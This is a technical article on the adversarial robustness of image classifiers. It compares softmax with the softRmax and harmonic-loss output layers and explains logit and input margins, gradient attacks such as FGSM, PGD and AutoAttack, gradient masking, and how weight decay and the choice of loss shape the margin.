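# Adversarial robustness of probabilistic classifiers with conservative output layers

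## Probabilities, margins and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog and truck. Most classifiers are neural networks, and they output a probability for each class as well as a label. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too slight for a person to notice can make such a network choose the wrong class. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is how well a classifier keeps its correct labels when someone deliberately makes such changes.

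A network's output function, the last step of its computation, produces the probabilities. Nearly all networks use softmax, which can give near-certain probabilities for inputs unlike anything in the training data, so some researchers have looked for a more conservative function. Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, proposed a replacement named softRmax and reported that this change alone made networks harder to fool, without adversarial training. Adversarial training, the usual defence, trains the network on inputs that an attack has just altered and takes a lot of computation. How much an output function can improve robustness depends on how probabilities, labels and attacks are related.

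### From an image to a loss

The network receives a colour image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, scaled to between 0 and 1. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives a list of 3,072 numbers. The network passes this list through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions to produce one raw score per class, called a logit. The logits are written z, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

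Softmax turns logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) for K classes.

Suppose a picture of a cat produces logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Adding the same constant to all three logits does not change these probabilities. Multiplying the logits by 10 leaves the label as "cat" but raises its probability to within about two parts in a billion of 1.

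Training usually measures the network's error with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. In the example the loss is 0.17. If the picture had shown a dog, it would have been 2.17. Training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. An attacker can use the same loss, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase it.

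### Two margins

The logit margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit of any other class. For the cat it is 4 − 2 = 2, and any positive value means a correct label. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class, measured as a distance in the space of images. An attacker has to make a change at least this large.

The smallest change depends on how size is measured, and two measures are standard. The maximum norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number in the list. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A maximum-norm limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in which image files store it. A Euclidean limit of 0.5, also common on CIFAR-10, lets the attacker change one value by half its range, or many values by very little.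 Researchers write the limit as ε (epsilon). The threat model consists of the norm, the limit and the requirement that the result is still a valid image.

For a single linear layer, the input margin against a rival class is exactly the logit margin divided by the size of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. Under a Euclidean limit on the perturbation, this size is the Euclidean length of the difference; under a maximum-norm limit, it is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give the same formula for the last layer of a deep network, where it measures distance between internal features rather than between images.

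Suppose the logit margin of cat over dog is 2, and the weight vectors of the two classes differ by 0.05 in size at each of the 3,072 entries. The Euclidean length of the difference is about 2.77, so the Euclidean input margin is 0.72, and no perturbation within a limit of 0.5 can change the label from cat to dog. The absolute differences sum to 153.6, which gives a maximum-norm margin of 0.013, or 3.3/255, far below the usual limit of 8/255. It is this small because many tiny changes, each in the right direction, add up. (The calculation ignores pixels that are already fully black or white and cannot change further in that direction.) Multiplying all weights and biases by ten raises the logit margin to 20 and the softmax probability to almost exactly 1, but it also multiplies the weight differences by ten, so both input margins stay the same.

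A large logit margin does not by itself guarantee a large input margin, because the logits may change quickly as the image changes. If the logit margin changes by at most L per unit of change in the image (L is a Lipschitz constant), the input margin is at least the logit margin divided by L. In a deep network, L can vary a lot across image space, and Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) warn in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* that larger logit margins do not necessarily correspond to larger input margins.

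In practice, the images with the smallest input margins often also have the smallest logit margins, at least within one adversarially trained network. Exact input margins take too much computation for deep networks, so Ngnawé and colleagues estimated them for 10,000 test images with an attack that searches for the smallest successful change. They then measured the rank correlation between input margins and logit margins, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. It was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of 32 networks, and 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two. Both exceptions were trained with methods that try to enlarge input margins. The one at 0.43 is the network of Xu and colleagues, which is more robust than most of the other 31, so a low correlation does not imply that a network lacks robustness. These results also don't justify comparing logit margins between networks, because the rankings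 are of images within one network and the scales of logit margins may differ by any factor from one network to another.

### How attacks search

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every number by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J),

where J is the loss and ∇J its gradient at the image x. In the linear example this is the best possible attack in the maximum norm. With ε = 8/255 it lowers the logit margin by 4.8, from 2 to −2.8, and the network answers "dog".

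Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient at the original image may point in the wrong direction a short distance away. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) splits the move into T steps of size ε/T and computes a new gradient at each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random point within the limit ε. Its steps may add up to more than ε, so after each step it moves any pixel value that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) used ten PGD steps of 2/255 to produce training images, and forty steps for quick tests.

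All of these are white-box attacks, which need the target network's gradients. A transfer attack doesn't need them, because the attacker trains or borrows a substitute network, makes adversarial examples for it, and tries them on the target. Decision-based attacks need only the target's predicted label. The attacker typically starts from an image that the target puts in a different class from the original image, then moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong.

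A weak attack makes any defence look good, and for years researchers chose and tuned the attacks on their own defences. To replace this practice, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings to adjust. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses the model's output scores instead of gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

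Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published deterministic models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13. They present the suite as a minimum test. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) call it the community standard in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses it at 8/255 on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

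### A yardstick

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated kind and size. Images misclassified before the attack count as errors, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary ("clean") accuracy. As of April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack, lists 73.71% as the best known robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the maximum norm. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network achieved this after adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images, and its clean accuracy is 93.68%. An undefended network on the same list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

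The highest achievable accuracy on attacked images is probably below 100%. In a small trial with human viewers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people, too, get only about 90% of these images right, because roughly a tenth no longer fit their original label.

Recent progress at the top has been slow. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 defended models on this part of RobustBench, none from after 2024. Their robust accuracy averages 53.44%, and their clean accuracy is on average 7.6 points lower than that of undefended networks of the same or a similar design. Bunzel names a different leader, the 73.71% network with an added component called MeanSparse, which scores 75.28% under plain AutoAttack. RobustBench also records an attack that takes MeanSparse into account, and under it the score is 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the addition. Any claim that a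 new output layer improves robustness must likewise hold under an attack that takes the layer into account.

### What "conservative" and "smooth" mean

Wang and Loog call a classifier conservative if its probabilities fall back to the level of a random guess, 1/K for K classes, when an input lies far from the bulk of the training data. A conservative output layer does this by returning the probabilities towards 1/K when the logits are far from the values expected for any class. Softmax tends to do the opposite. As the scaled example above showed, scaling up the logits brings its top probability closer to 1. "Conservative" describes only how sure the classifier is, so the label it picks when unsure can still be right or wrong.

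"Smooth" is a looser word, and writers on robustness use it for three separate properties.

One way an output layer can be conservative is to give flatter probabilities for the same logits. Dividing the logits by a temperature T greater than 1 before softmax does this. With T = 4, the cat picture's logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and its probabilities become 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23. The classifier now appears less confident, but the picture is as far as before from the point where the prediction changes to "dog".

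A classifier's probabilities may also change little per unit of change in the input. This can protect a label, but only in proportion to the top class's lead. For example, raising the temperature makes the probabilities change more slowly as the image changes, but it also shrinks the lead of cat over dog from 0.73 to 0.19, and the two effects cancel at the boundary between the classes.

The last is randomised smoothing, in which the classifier labels many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise, and returns the most frequent label. This label can differ from the one for the clean image, so smoothing does produce a new classifier with new boundaries.

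### Why the order of the logits decides the label

Flattening the probabilities moved no boundary in the example, and the same is true for any output function s that keeps the order of the logits. For such a function, s_i(z) is greater than s_j(z) exactly when z_i is greater than z_j, for any two classes i and j. *Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020) calls these functions intra order-preserving. If the weights of a trained network are fixed and class c has the largest logit for some image x, then s_c exceeds every other probability, so c is the predicted class whether one reads the logits or the probabilities.

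This holds for every image x, so it also holds for x plus any perturbation. A perturbation that changes the label under one order-preserving output function changes it under all of them. With the weights fixed, the classifier therefore has the same adversarial examples, the same input margins, and the same robust accuracy against an ideal attacker who can search every allowed perturbation, whichever of these output functions it uses.

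Softmax preserves the order of the logits because the exponential function is increasing and all classes share one denominator. Dividing the logits by a positive temperature also preserves their order. SoftRmax weights each class by the inverse of the squared distance between the logit vector z and that class's one-hot vector. For class i, the squared distance is ‖z‖² − 2z_i + 1. Only the middle term differs between classes, so a larger logit means a smaller distance and a higher probability. Replacing softmax with softRmax in a trained network therefore doesn't change any predicted labels.

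A last step that mixes the logits through a full matrix, or adds a separate constant to each class, can reorder the logits and change the predicted label. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a prediction.

An order-preserving output function can therefore affect the measured robustness of labels in two ways. First, it can change training. The loss is computed through the output function, so a different function produces different gradients for the weights, and the trained network may have different decision boundaries. Second, it can change the attack, because FGSM and PGD normally follow gradients to increase a loss computed through the same function. If those gradients no longer lead to adversarial examples that still exist, a problem known as gradient masking, the measured robust accuracy rises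 while the true robust accuracy stays the same.

The second effect can be very large. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network from 2019 with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy fell only to 79.67% under the part of AutoAttack that works by increasing the cross-entropy loss, but to 40.22% under the whole suite. In a separate run with ordinary PGD, they divided the network's logits by constants of up to 1,000, which does not change the predicted labels, and PGD became far more effective.

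Wang and Loog argue that training with softRmax widens margins, and that its loss sends gradient attacks on some images away from the boundary. Only the wider margins can help against an attacker who doesn't follow the gradient of that loss. This argument covers only the predicted labels. A system that refuses to answer below some confidence level acts on the probabilities, so the choice of output function matters even when the weights are fixed.

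For labels, an experiment can separate the two effects. An evaluator can take a network trained with softRmax and either remove the output function and attack the logits directly, or use a decision-based attack, which does not use the probabilities. If the network is still more robust than one trained in the same way with softmax, the difference is due to the weights.

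## How softRmax replaces softmax and where it lowers confidence

Softmax and softRmax can both be read as comparing a logit vector with one fixed point per class. The point for class i is the unit vector e_i, which has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. With the classes cat, dog and truck, the point for cat is (1, 0, 0). The functions differ in how quickly a class loses weight as the logits move away from its point.

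### Softmax as a comparison of Gaussians

Wang and Loog derive softmax from Gaussian densities, one centred on each unit vector e_i and all with the same spread in every direction. At a logit vector z, the density for class i is proportional to exp(−‖z − e_i‖²/2). If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives each class a probability equal to its share of the summed densities, which simplifies to the usual softmax formula, where no distances appear.

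Since the squared distance is ‖z‖² − 2z_i + 1,

exp(−‖z − e_i‖²/2) = exp(−‖z‖²/2) · exp(z_i) · exp(−1/2).

The first and last factors are the same for every class, so they cancel in the division. This leaves exp(z_i) divided by the sum of the exponentials over all classes, which is softmax.

The derivation explains why softmax is so confident far from the unit vectors. Gaussians have very thin tails, so every class density is tiny there, but the ratio between the densities of classes i and j is exp(z_i − z_j), which has no upper limit. Training also pushes the logits well beyond the unit vectors, because with ten classes softmax gives a class a probability of only 0.23 at its own unit vector.

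### From the Gaussian to an inverse square

Wang and Loog took their replacement from the Cauchy distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²). It falls polynomially: far from the centre, doubling the distance divides the density by about four. SoftRmax uses the same power of the distance but drops the 1:

p_i = (1/‖z − e_i‖²) / (1/‖z − e_1‖² + … + 1/‖z − e_K‖²).

Keeping the 1 would prevent the function from giving any class a high probability when there are many classes. The squared distance between any two classes' unit vectors is 2, so at a class's own unit vector, that class would have a weight of 1 and every other class a weight of 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. With ten classes, its probability there would be 1/(1 + 9/3) = 0.25, and the highest it could reach, slightly beyond the unit vector, would be about 0.28. With 100 classes, the probability at the unit vector would be 0.03.

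Without the 1, a class's weight grows without limit as the logits approach its unit vector, and its probability approaches 1. The formula divides by zero at the vector itself, so software needs a small safeguard there. Also, 1/d² is not a probability density in any number of dimensions because its integral is infinite, so the Bayesian interpretation that holds exactly for softmax is only an analogy for softRmax.

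In the bachelor's thesis *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function*, which Loog supervised, Ingendaa (2024) suspects that the Euclidean distance and the unit vectors play no direct role in softRmax's robustness. Both come from the Gaussian form of softmax. The unit vectors do affect the shape of the function, though, because they set the scale of the logits. If the class centres were ten times as far from the origin as the unit vectors are, logits of (10, 0) would give the first class a probability of 1 instead of 0.55.

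### Two classes and ten

For two classes, let m = z_1 − z_2 be the lead of the first logit over the second, and let s = z_1 + z_2. The softRmax probability of the first class is then

p_1 = 1/2 + m / (m² + (s − 1)² + 1).

The second term has the same sign as m, so the class with the larger logit still gets the higher probability. But when |m| is large, that class's lead shrinks as |m| grows, because the denominator contains m squared. For logits of (3, 0), the squared distances to the two unit vectors are 4 and 10, so the probability of the first class is 10/14, or 0.71.

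The table gives the probability of the first class when its logit takes the value on the left and all other logits are 0.

| First logit | Softmax, 2 classes | SoftRmax, 2 classes | Softmax, 10 classes | SoftRmax, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.55 | 0.9996 | 0.12 |
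| 100 | almost exactly 1 | 0.505 | almost exactly 1 | 0.102 |

With ten classes, softRmax is confident only in a small neighbourhood of each unit vector. The first class has a probability of at least 0.9 only while its logit is between about 0.85 and 1.17. With two classes, the range is 0.61 to 1.64. Far from the origin, the gap between the top probability and 1/K shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the logit vector.

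Replacing softmax with softRmax after training would therefore make a network's predictions look very uncertain. For the cat picture with logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gave cat a probability of 0.84, while softRmax gives 0.40 for cat, 0.31 for dog and 0.28 for truck. These softRmax probabilities are of little use because the network wasn't trained to move its logits toward the unit vectors.

Training with softRmax moves an image's logits towards the one-hot vector of its class. If the first class is correct, logits of (3, 0) have a larger margin than (1, 0), but their cross-entropy loss is 0.34 instead of 0. Gradient descent therefore pulls the first logit back towards 1. With softmax, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so larger logits can always reduce it further. Wang and Loog start from this difference when they argue that softRmax restrains the weights and widens the input margin.

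### How steep the boundary is

Near the unit vectors, softRmax is steeper than softmax. On the line between the two unit vectors, s equals 1 and the formula reduces to 1/2 + m/(m² + 1). At the boundary, where m = 0, the slope of the probability with respect to the logit margin is 1, compared with 1/4 for softmax. Ingendaa also notes the steep rise between 0 and 1 and considers softRmax overly sensitive to small differences in that range.

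On the boundary between two classes, the slope of softRmax's class probability with respect to the logit difference is 1/((s − 1)² + 1), where s is the sum of the two logits. Softmax has a slope of 1/4 along the whole boundary because it depends only on the difference between the logits. SoftRmax's slope is lower than 1/4 when s is more than about 1.73 away from 1. For tied logits of (5, 5), it is only 1/82.

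Wang and Loog describe softRmax's probabilities as changing softly and softmax's as changing steeply. This is right only relative to the margins that each kind of training produces. The target margin in softRmax training is 1. If a softmax network typically reaches a margin of 10, its probability is already 0.92 a quarter of the way from the boundary to that margin, at m = 2.5. For softRmax, the probability a quarter of the way to its target, at m = 0.25, is 0.74. Measured this way, softmax is steeper at the boundary once its typical margin exceeds 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98. Steepness in the image itself also depends on how quickly the logits change with the pixels.

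### The same change in linear discriminant analysis

Wang and Loog make the same replacement in linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a Gaussian to the inputs of each class, with a shared covariance, and applies Bayes' rule. In their one-dimensional example, the inputs of one class are spread evenly between −2 and −1 and those of the other between 1 and 2. The fitted means are close to −1.5 and 1.5, and the variance is close to 1/12. For an input of 10, far outside the training data, LDA gives odds of about e^360 to 1 in favour of the second class.

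SoftRmax replaces the Gaussians with Student's t-distributions, which are also bell-shaped but have polynomial tails. The Cauchy distribution is one example. With Cauchy densities at the same two means, the probability of the second class would be about 0.65 for an input of 10 and 0.515 for an input of 100. The probabilities approach 1/K far from the means only if the densities of all classes fall with the same power of the distance and have the same width. If one density fell as 1/x² and another as 1/x⁴, the class with the heavier tail would get nearly all the probability in both directions. If the widths differed, the probabilities would settle at values other than 1/K. SoftRmax meets both conditions because it uses the same term for every class.

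Wang and Loog also tested polynomial tails on covariate shift, where the training and target inputs follow different distributions. A standard remedy is to weight each training example by the ratio of the two densities at that point, raised to a power λ. They drew 150 training inputs from a Gaussian with mean 1.1 and standard deviation 0.5, and 100 target inputs from a Gaussian with mean 2.1 and standard deviation 0.59. After estimating both densities, they added five outliers between −5 and −4 to the training set and fitted a regression.

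With Gaussian density estimates, the fit followed the outliers for every λ other than 0, but with t-distributions it did not. The ratio of the two true Gaussian densities rises from 0.15 at −4 to 4.1 at −5, so one unit of distance multiplies an outlier's weight by almost 30. The experiment is a single toy regression without a neural network, and it tests polynomial tails in density estimates rather than softRmax.

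### Inputs far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the best theoretical case against softmax for deep networks. Many image classifiers use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between layers of weighted sums. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant.

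Hein and colleagues multiply an input x by an ever larger number α. Since there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled input eventually stays in one region, where every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes have exactly the same weights in that region, one logit outgrows all the others for almost every x, and the softmax probability of its class tends to 1. Dividing the logits by a temperature only slows this down, because the differences between them still grow without limit.

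The theorem concerns unbounded inputs, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so Hein and colleagues also tested the construction on real networks. They multiplied images of uniform random noise by the smallest α that gave 99.9% confidence. For their CIFAR-10 network, the median α was 8.1. After they moved the pixel values back into the valid range, 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. Even without scaling, the network's mean top probability on images outside its ten classes was 0.83 for smoothed noise and 0.80 for photographs of house numbers, compared with 0.95 for CIFAR-10 test images.

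The same argument gives the opposite result for softRmax. If no two classes have the same weights in the final region, at most one logit can stay constant for almost every x. The logit vector therefore grows without limit, and the softRmax probabilities tend to 1/K. In Wang and Loog's empirical example, an FGSM attack on handwritten digits with ε = 100 (a hundred times the whole pixel range), misclassified images had probabilities of around 1/K with softRmax and 1 with softmax.

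Wang and Loog state the limit more broadly, for any input whose length grows without bound, but this is false. SoftRmax guarantees low confidence when the *logits* are far from the unit vectors, and a distant input can still have logits close to one of them.

For example, a single linear layer that maps the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image to ten logits has at least 3,062 independent directions in which the input can change without changing any logit. If an input's logits equal the unit vector for cat, softRmax still gives cat a probability of 1 after the input moves any distance in these directions. A randomly chosen direction almost never has this property exactly, which is why the limit holds along almost every ray. But softRmax assigns full confidence to some inputs at every distance from the data. Deep ReLU networks also have directions that leave the logits unchanged, at least within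 each linear region.

The limit has little direct relevance to valid images, because two CIFAR-10 images can be at most about 55 apart in Euclidean distance. SoftRmax's confidence on an unfamiliar photograph depends on where the trained network maps it. If the photograph shares enough features with the training images of some class, its logits may land near that class's unit vector. Wang and Loog leave detecting unfamiliar inputs to later research.

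Hein and colleagues prove a guarantee in input space for another kind of model, the radial basis function network. Each of its logits is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training input x_l, where γ sets how quickly they fade. Far from all training inputs every term vanishes, all logits approach 0, and softmax gives 1/K. The probabilities are within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training input satisfies

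r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(α / log(1 + Kε)),

where α is now the largest summed difference between the weights of any two classes. For ten classes, γ = 1, α = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough. This model uses ordinary softmax, with its thin Gaussian tails, and is still cautious far from the data. Polynomial tails in the output function are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for caution about distant inputs. What matters is how the network and its output function work together. Hein and colleagues call a similar guarantee for neural networks an important open problem.

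### Harmonic loss: learned centres and a free exponent

Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, use the same inverse-distance form for a different purpose. They wanted networks whose weights are easier to interpret and which need less data to generalise. Their output layer skips the logits and measures the distance d_i between the network's last internal feature vector and a centre w_i for each class. The probabilities are

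p_i = (1/d_i^n) / (1/d_1^n + … + 1/d_K^n),

and the harmonic loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The network learns the centres during training, and the exponent n is a setting. SoftRmax is the case in which n is 2, the logit vector takes the place of the feature vector, and the centres are fixed at the unit vectors.

The function's confidence depends heavily on the exponent n. Baek and colleagues used n = 1 for small algorithmic tasks and n ≈ 28 for a version of the language model GPT-2. With two classes, unit vectors as centres and a feature vector of (10, 0), the nearer class gets a probability of 0.55 when n = 2 and 0.96 when n = 28. At (100, 0), the two values are 0.505 and 0.57. The probabilities still approach 1/K with the larger exponent, but much further from the centres.

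As with softRmax, the harmonic loss has its minimum at a finite point, where an image's features coincide with the centre of its class. Baek and colleagues used it to train a single-layer network on handwritten digits and reached 92.49% accuracy, against 92.50% with softmax and cross-entropy. The learned centres looked like images of the digits. Their harmonic GPT-2 ended with a validation loss of 3.146, against 3.159 for the standard model, but the harmonic model's learning rate was also ten times as high.

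Baek and colleagues also compare the predicted labels on a toy problem with five points in a plane, one surrounded by the other four. The harmonic layer classified all five correctly, which their softmax layer could not do because it had no bias terms. A linear layer with biases can draw exactly the same boundaries as the harmonic layer, because the nearest centre is always the one with the largest value of w_i · x − ‖w_i‖²/2, which is a linear score plus a constant. As with softRmax, any remaining difference in the labels must come from training.

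Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, replaced the Euclidean distance with several others, including the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences, and the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations between features. They compared these on image classifiers and language models, and found that cosine distance, which measures only the angle between the feature vector and the centre, was the most reliable overall.

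Cosine distance is a poor choice for lowering confidence far from the data. Scaling up a feature vector doesn't change its angle to any other vector, so the probabilities stay the same instead of returning to 1/K. The variant that did best in these comparisons therefore lacks the property for which Wang and Loog designed softRmax.

Of the inverse-distance layers described here, only softRmax has published results under adversarial attack. Baek and colleagues examined interpretability, data needs and the speed of generalisation, while Miller-Golub and colleagues judged their variants on performance, interpretability and carbon emissions.

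## Weight size, weight decay and the width of the margin

Any real gain in robustness from softRmax must come from the weights learned in training. Wang and Loog attribute the gain to a limit on the size of the weights, but weight size affects the margin only through training.

### Steepness and distance in logistic regression

Logistic regression is the two-class version of a linear layer with softmax. It computes a single score, s = w · x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant called the bias. The first class gets the probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)). The score corresponds to the difference between two logits, and the boundary is where the score is 0.

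The Euclidean distance from an input x to the boundary is |w · x + b|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. When an input crosses the boundary at a right angle, the predicted probability changes at a rate of ‖w‖/4 per unit of distance.

If w = (3, 4), its length is 5, and an input with a score of 2 has a probability of 0.88. The input's distance from the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4, and the slope of the probability at the boundary is 1.25. Doubling w and b raises the score to 4, the probability to 0.98 and the slope to 2.5. The length of w also doubles to 10, so the distance is still 4/10 = 0.4. The scale of the weights therefore sets the steepness but doesn't affect the distance, because the boundary's position depends only on the direction of w and the ratio b/‖w‖.

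During training, the scale of w also determines which examples can still move the boundary. Each example changes w in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of its correct class. Suppose two correctly classified examples lie 0.2 and 1 from the boundary. If ‖w‖ is 1, their values of 1 − p are 0.45 and 0.27, so both influence w. If ‖w‖ is 10, the values are 0.12 and 0.00005, and the nearer example has more than 2,600 times the influence of the other.

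### How an L2 penalty turns the boundary

An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where λ sets its strength. The gradient of this term is λw, so every step of plain gradient descent also shrinks the weights by a small fixed fraction, which is known as weight decay. Shrinking the weights and bias together would not by itself move the boundary, but it keeps 1 − p from vanishing for distant examples, so they help determine where the boundary goes.

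*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (Tanay and Griffin, 2018) analyses the logistic loss for very small and very large weights. Let d be an example's distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the example is misclassified. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−‖w‖d)), where w is the weight vector. For small ‖w‖ this is close to ln 2 − ‖w‖d/2, so all examples count equally and training maximises the average of d. For large ‖w‖ the loss is close to 0 for correctly classified examples and to ‖w‖|d| for misclassified ones, so training mostly reduces the distance by which examples are misclassified. Tanay and Griffin compare weight decay to a softmax temperature, because smaller weights also flatten the probabilities. Unlike a temperature applied after training, weight decay can move the boundary.

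The average of d has a simple geometric form. If both classes have equally many examples, it is

average distance = ½ · D · cos θ,

where D is the distance between the mean images of the two classes and θ is the angle between w and the line that joins them. At θ = 0 the average distance has its largest possible value, D/2. At 60 degrees it has halved, and near 90 degrees it is close to 0, although the classifier may still label every training image correctly. Tanay and Griffin argue that boundaries tilt in this way when training fits a few awkward examples by using directions in which the images hardly vary.

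They tested this with support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that combine an L2 penalty with the hinge loss, which is 0 for any example whose score is at least 1 on the correct side. For every pair of digits in MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, they trained 81 SVMs on 3,000 images per class, with λ between 0.1 and 10 million. Stronger penalties gave larger average distances but more training errors, and test error was lowest at intermediate penalties. At the strongest penalties, the boundary had almost the best direction but could lie in the wrong place, because the average distance does not depend on the bias. The SVMs that separated 1s from 8s made very many errors at these penalties.

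The same idea worked in a small neural network. Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, on all ten MNIST digits with a weight decay of either 0.0001 or 0.1. The stronger decay lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. They then set each network's temperature so that both had the same median confidence, and altered one image of each digit until the network assigned a wrong digit a probability of 0.95. The network with stronger decay required larger changes, and these looked more like parts of the target digit. Because the median confidence was the same, flatter probabilities alone don't explain the difference. However, they tested only ten images and gave no average size for the changes.

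Tanay and Griffin also describe a failed attempt by Goodfellow and two colleagues, who penalised the absolute values of the weights in another kind of MNIST network. With a coefficient of 0.0025, the network had more than 5% training error, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit. In Tanay and Griffin's own experience, weight decay helps less as networks become more nonlinear.

### Which losses find the widest margin

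Suppose instead that there is no penalty and that a linear classifier can label all the training examples correctly. Scaling up the weights of such a classifier always lowers the logistic loss, so the weights grow without bound and only their direction can converge. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that it converges to the direction of the hard-margin SVM, the classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Researchers call this an implicit bias of gradient descent because no term in the loss specifies it. The two examples above show why it occurs. As ‖w‖ grows, the gradient comes to depend almost entirely on the nearest examples.

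Convergence is very slow. With a fixed step size, the shortfall from the widest margin falls only as 1/log(t) after t steps, so the shortfall after a million steps is still half what it was after 1,000. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) also proved this rate in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, and improved it to log(t)/√t for linear models with an exponential loss by using much larger steps to compensate for the vanishing gradients.

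Explicit penalties lead to the same kind of solution when their strength is reduced towards 0. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, credit Rosset and co-authors with an early proof, from 2004, for the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The choice of penalty matters to an attacker because an L2 penalty favours the widest margin in Euclidean distance, while an L1 penalty favours the widest margin in the maximum norm, where the margin is the score divided by the sum of absolute weights.

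Ji and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers trained with any convex loss that falls strictly towards 0, gradient descent and a vanishing L2 penalty lead to the same weight direction whenever either settles on one. This direction depends on the tail of the loss, meaning how quickly the loss falls for large scores. Exponential tails, such as the logistic loss's, always lead to the widest margin. With a tail that falls as 1/s^b, where s is the score, the margin can be as small as order n^(−1/(b+1)) for n training examples.

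The tail of the loss affects the width of the margin. If 1,000 examples of class A lie at (1, 0), a single example of class B lies at (0, −1), and the boundary passes through the origin, the widest margin has w pointing along (1, 1), with every example 0.71 from the boundary. A loss that falls as 1/s instead makes w point along (10, 1), which puts the class B example only 0.1 from the boundary. This happens because the 1,000 examples still produce a substantial gradient at high scores and together outweigh the single one. With an exponential loss, the two weights never differ by more than ln 1,000, or 6.9, however large they become, so their ratio tends to 1.

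This result does not apply to softRmax, even though softRmax is built on polynomials. Its loss is not convex, and it reaches 0 at a finite point and then rises again. The guarantee for exponential tails therefore does not cover softRmax, and the bad cases for polynomial tails do not directly apply to it either.

### The nearest example and the average example

In these theorems, the widest margin is the greatest possible distance between the boundary and the *nearest* training example. Robust accuracy depends on how many test images lie further than ε from the boundary, and one unusually close training image hardly affects that number. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the average distance from the boundary is the better guide, and that standard training reduces it.

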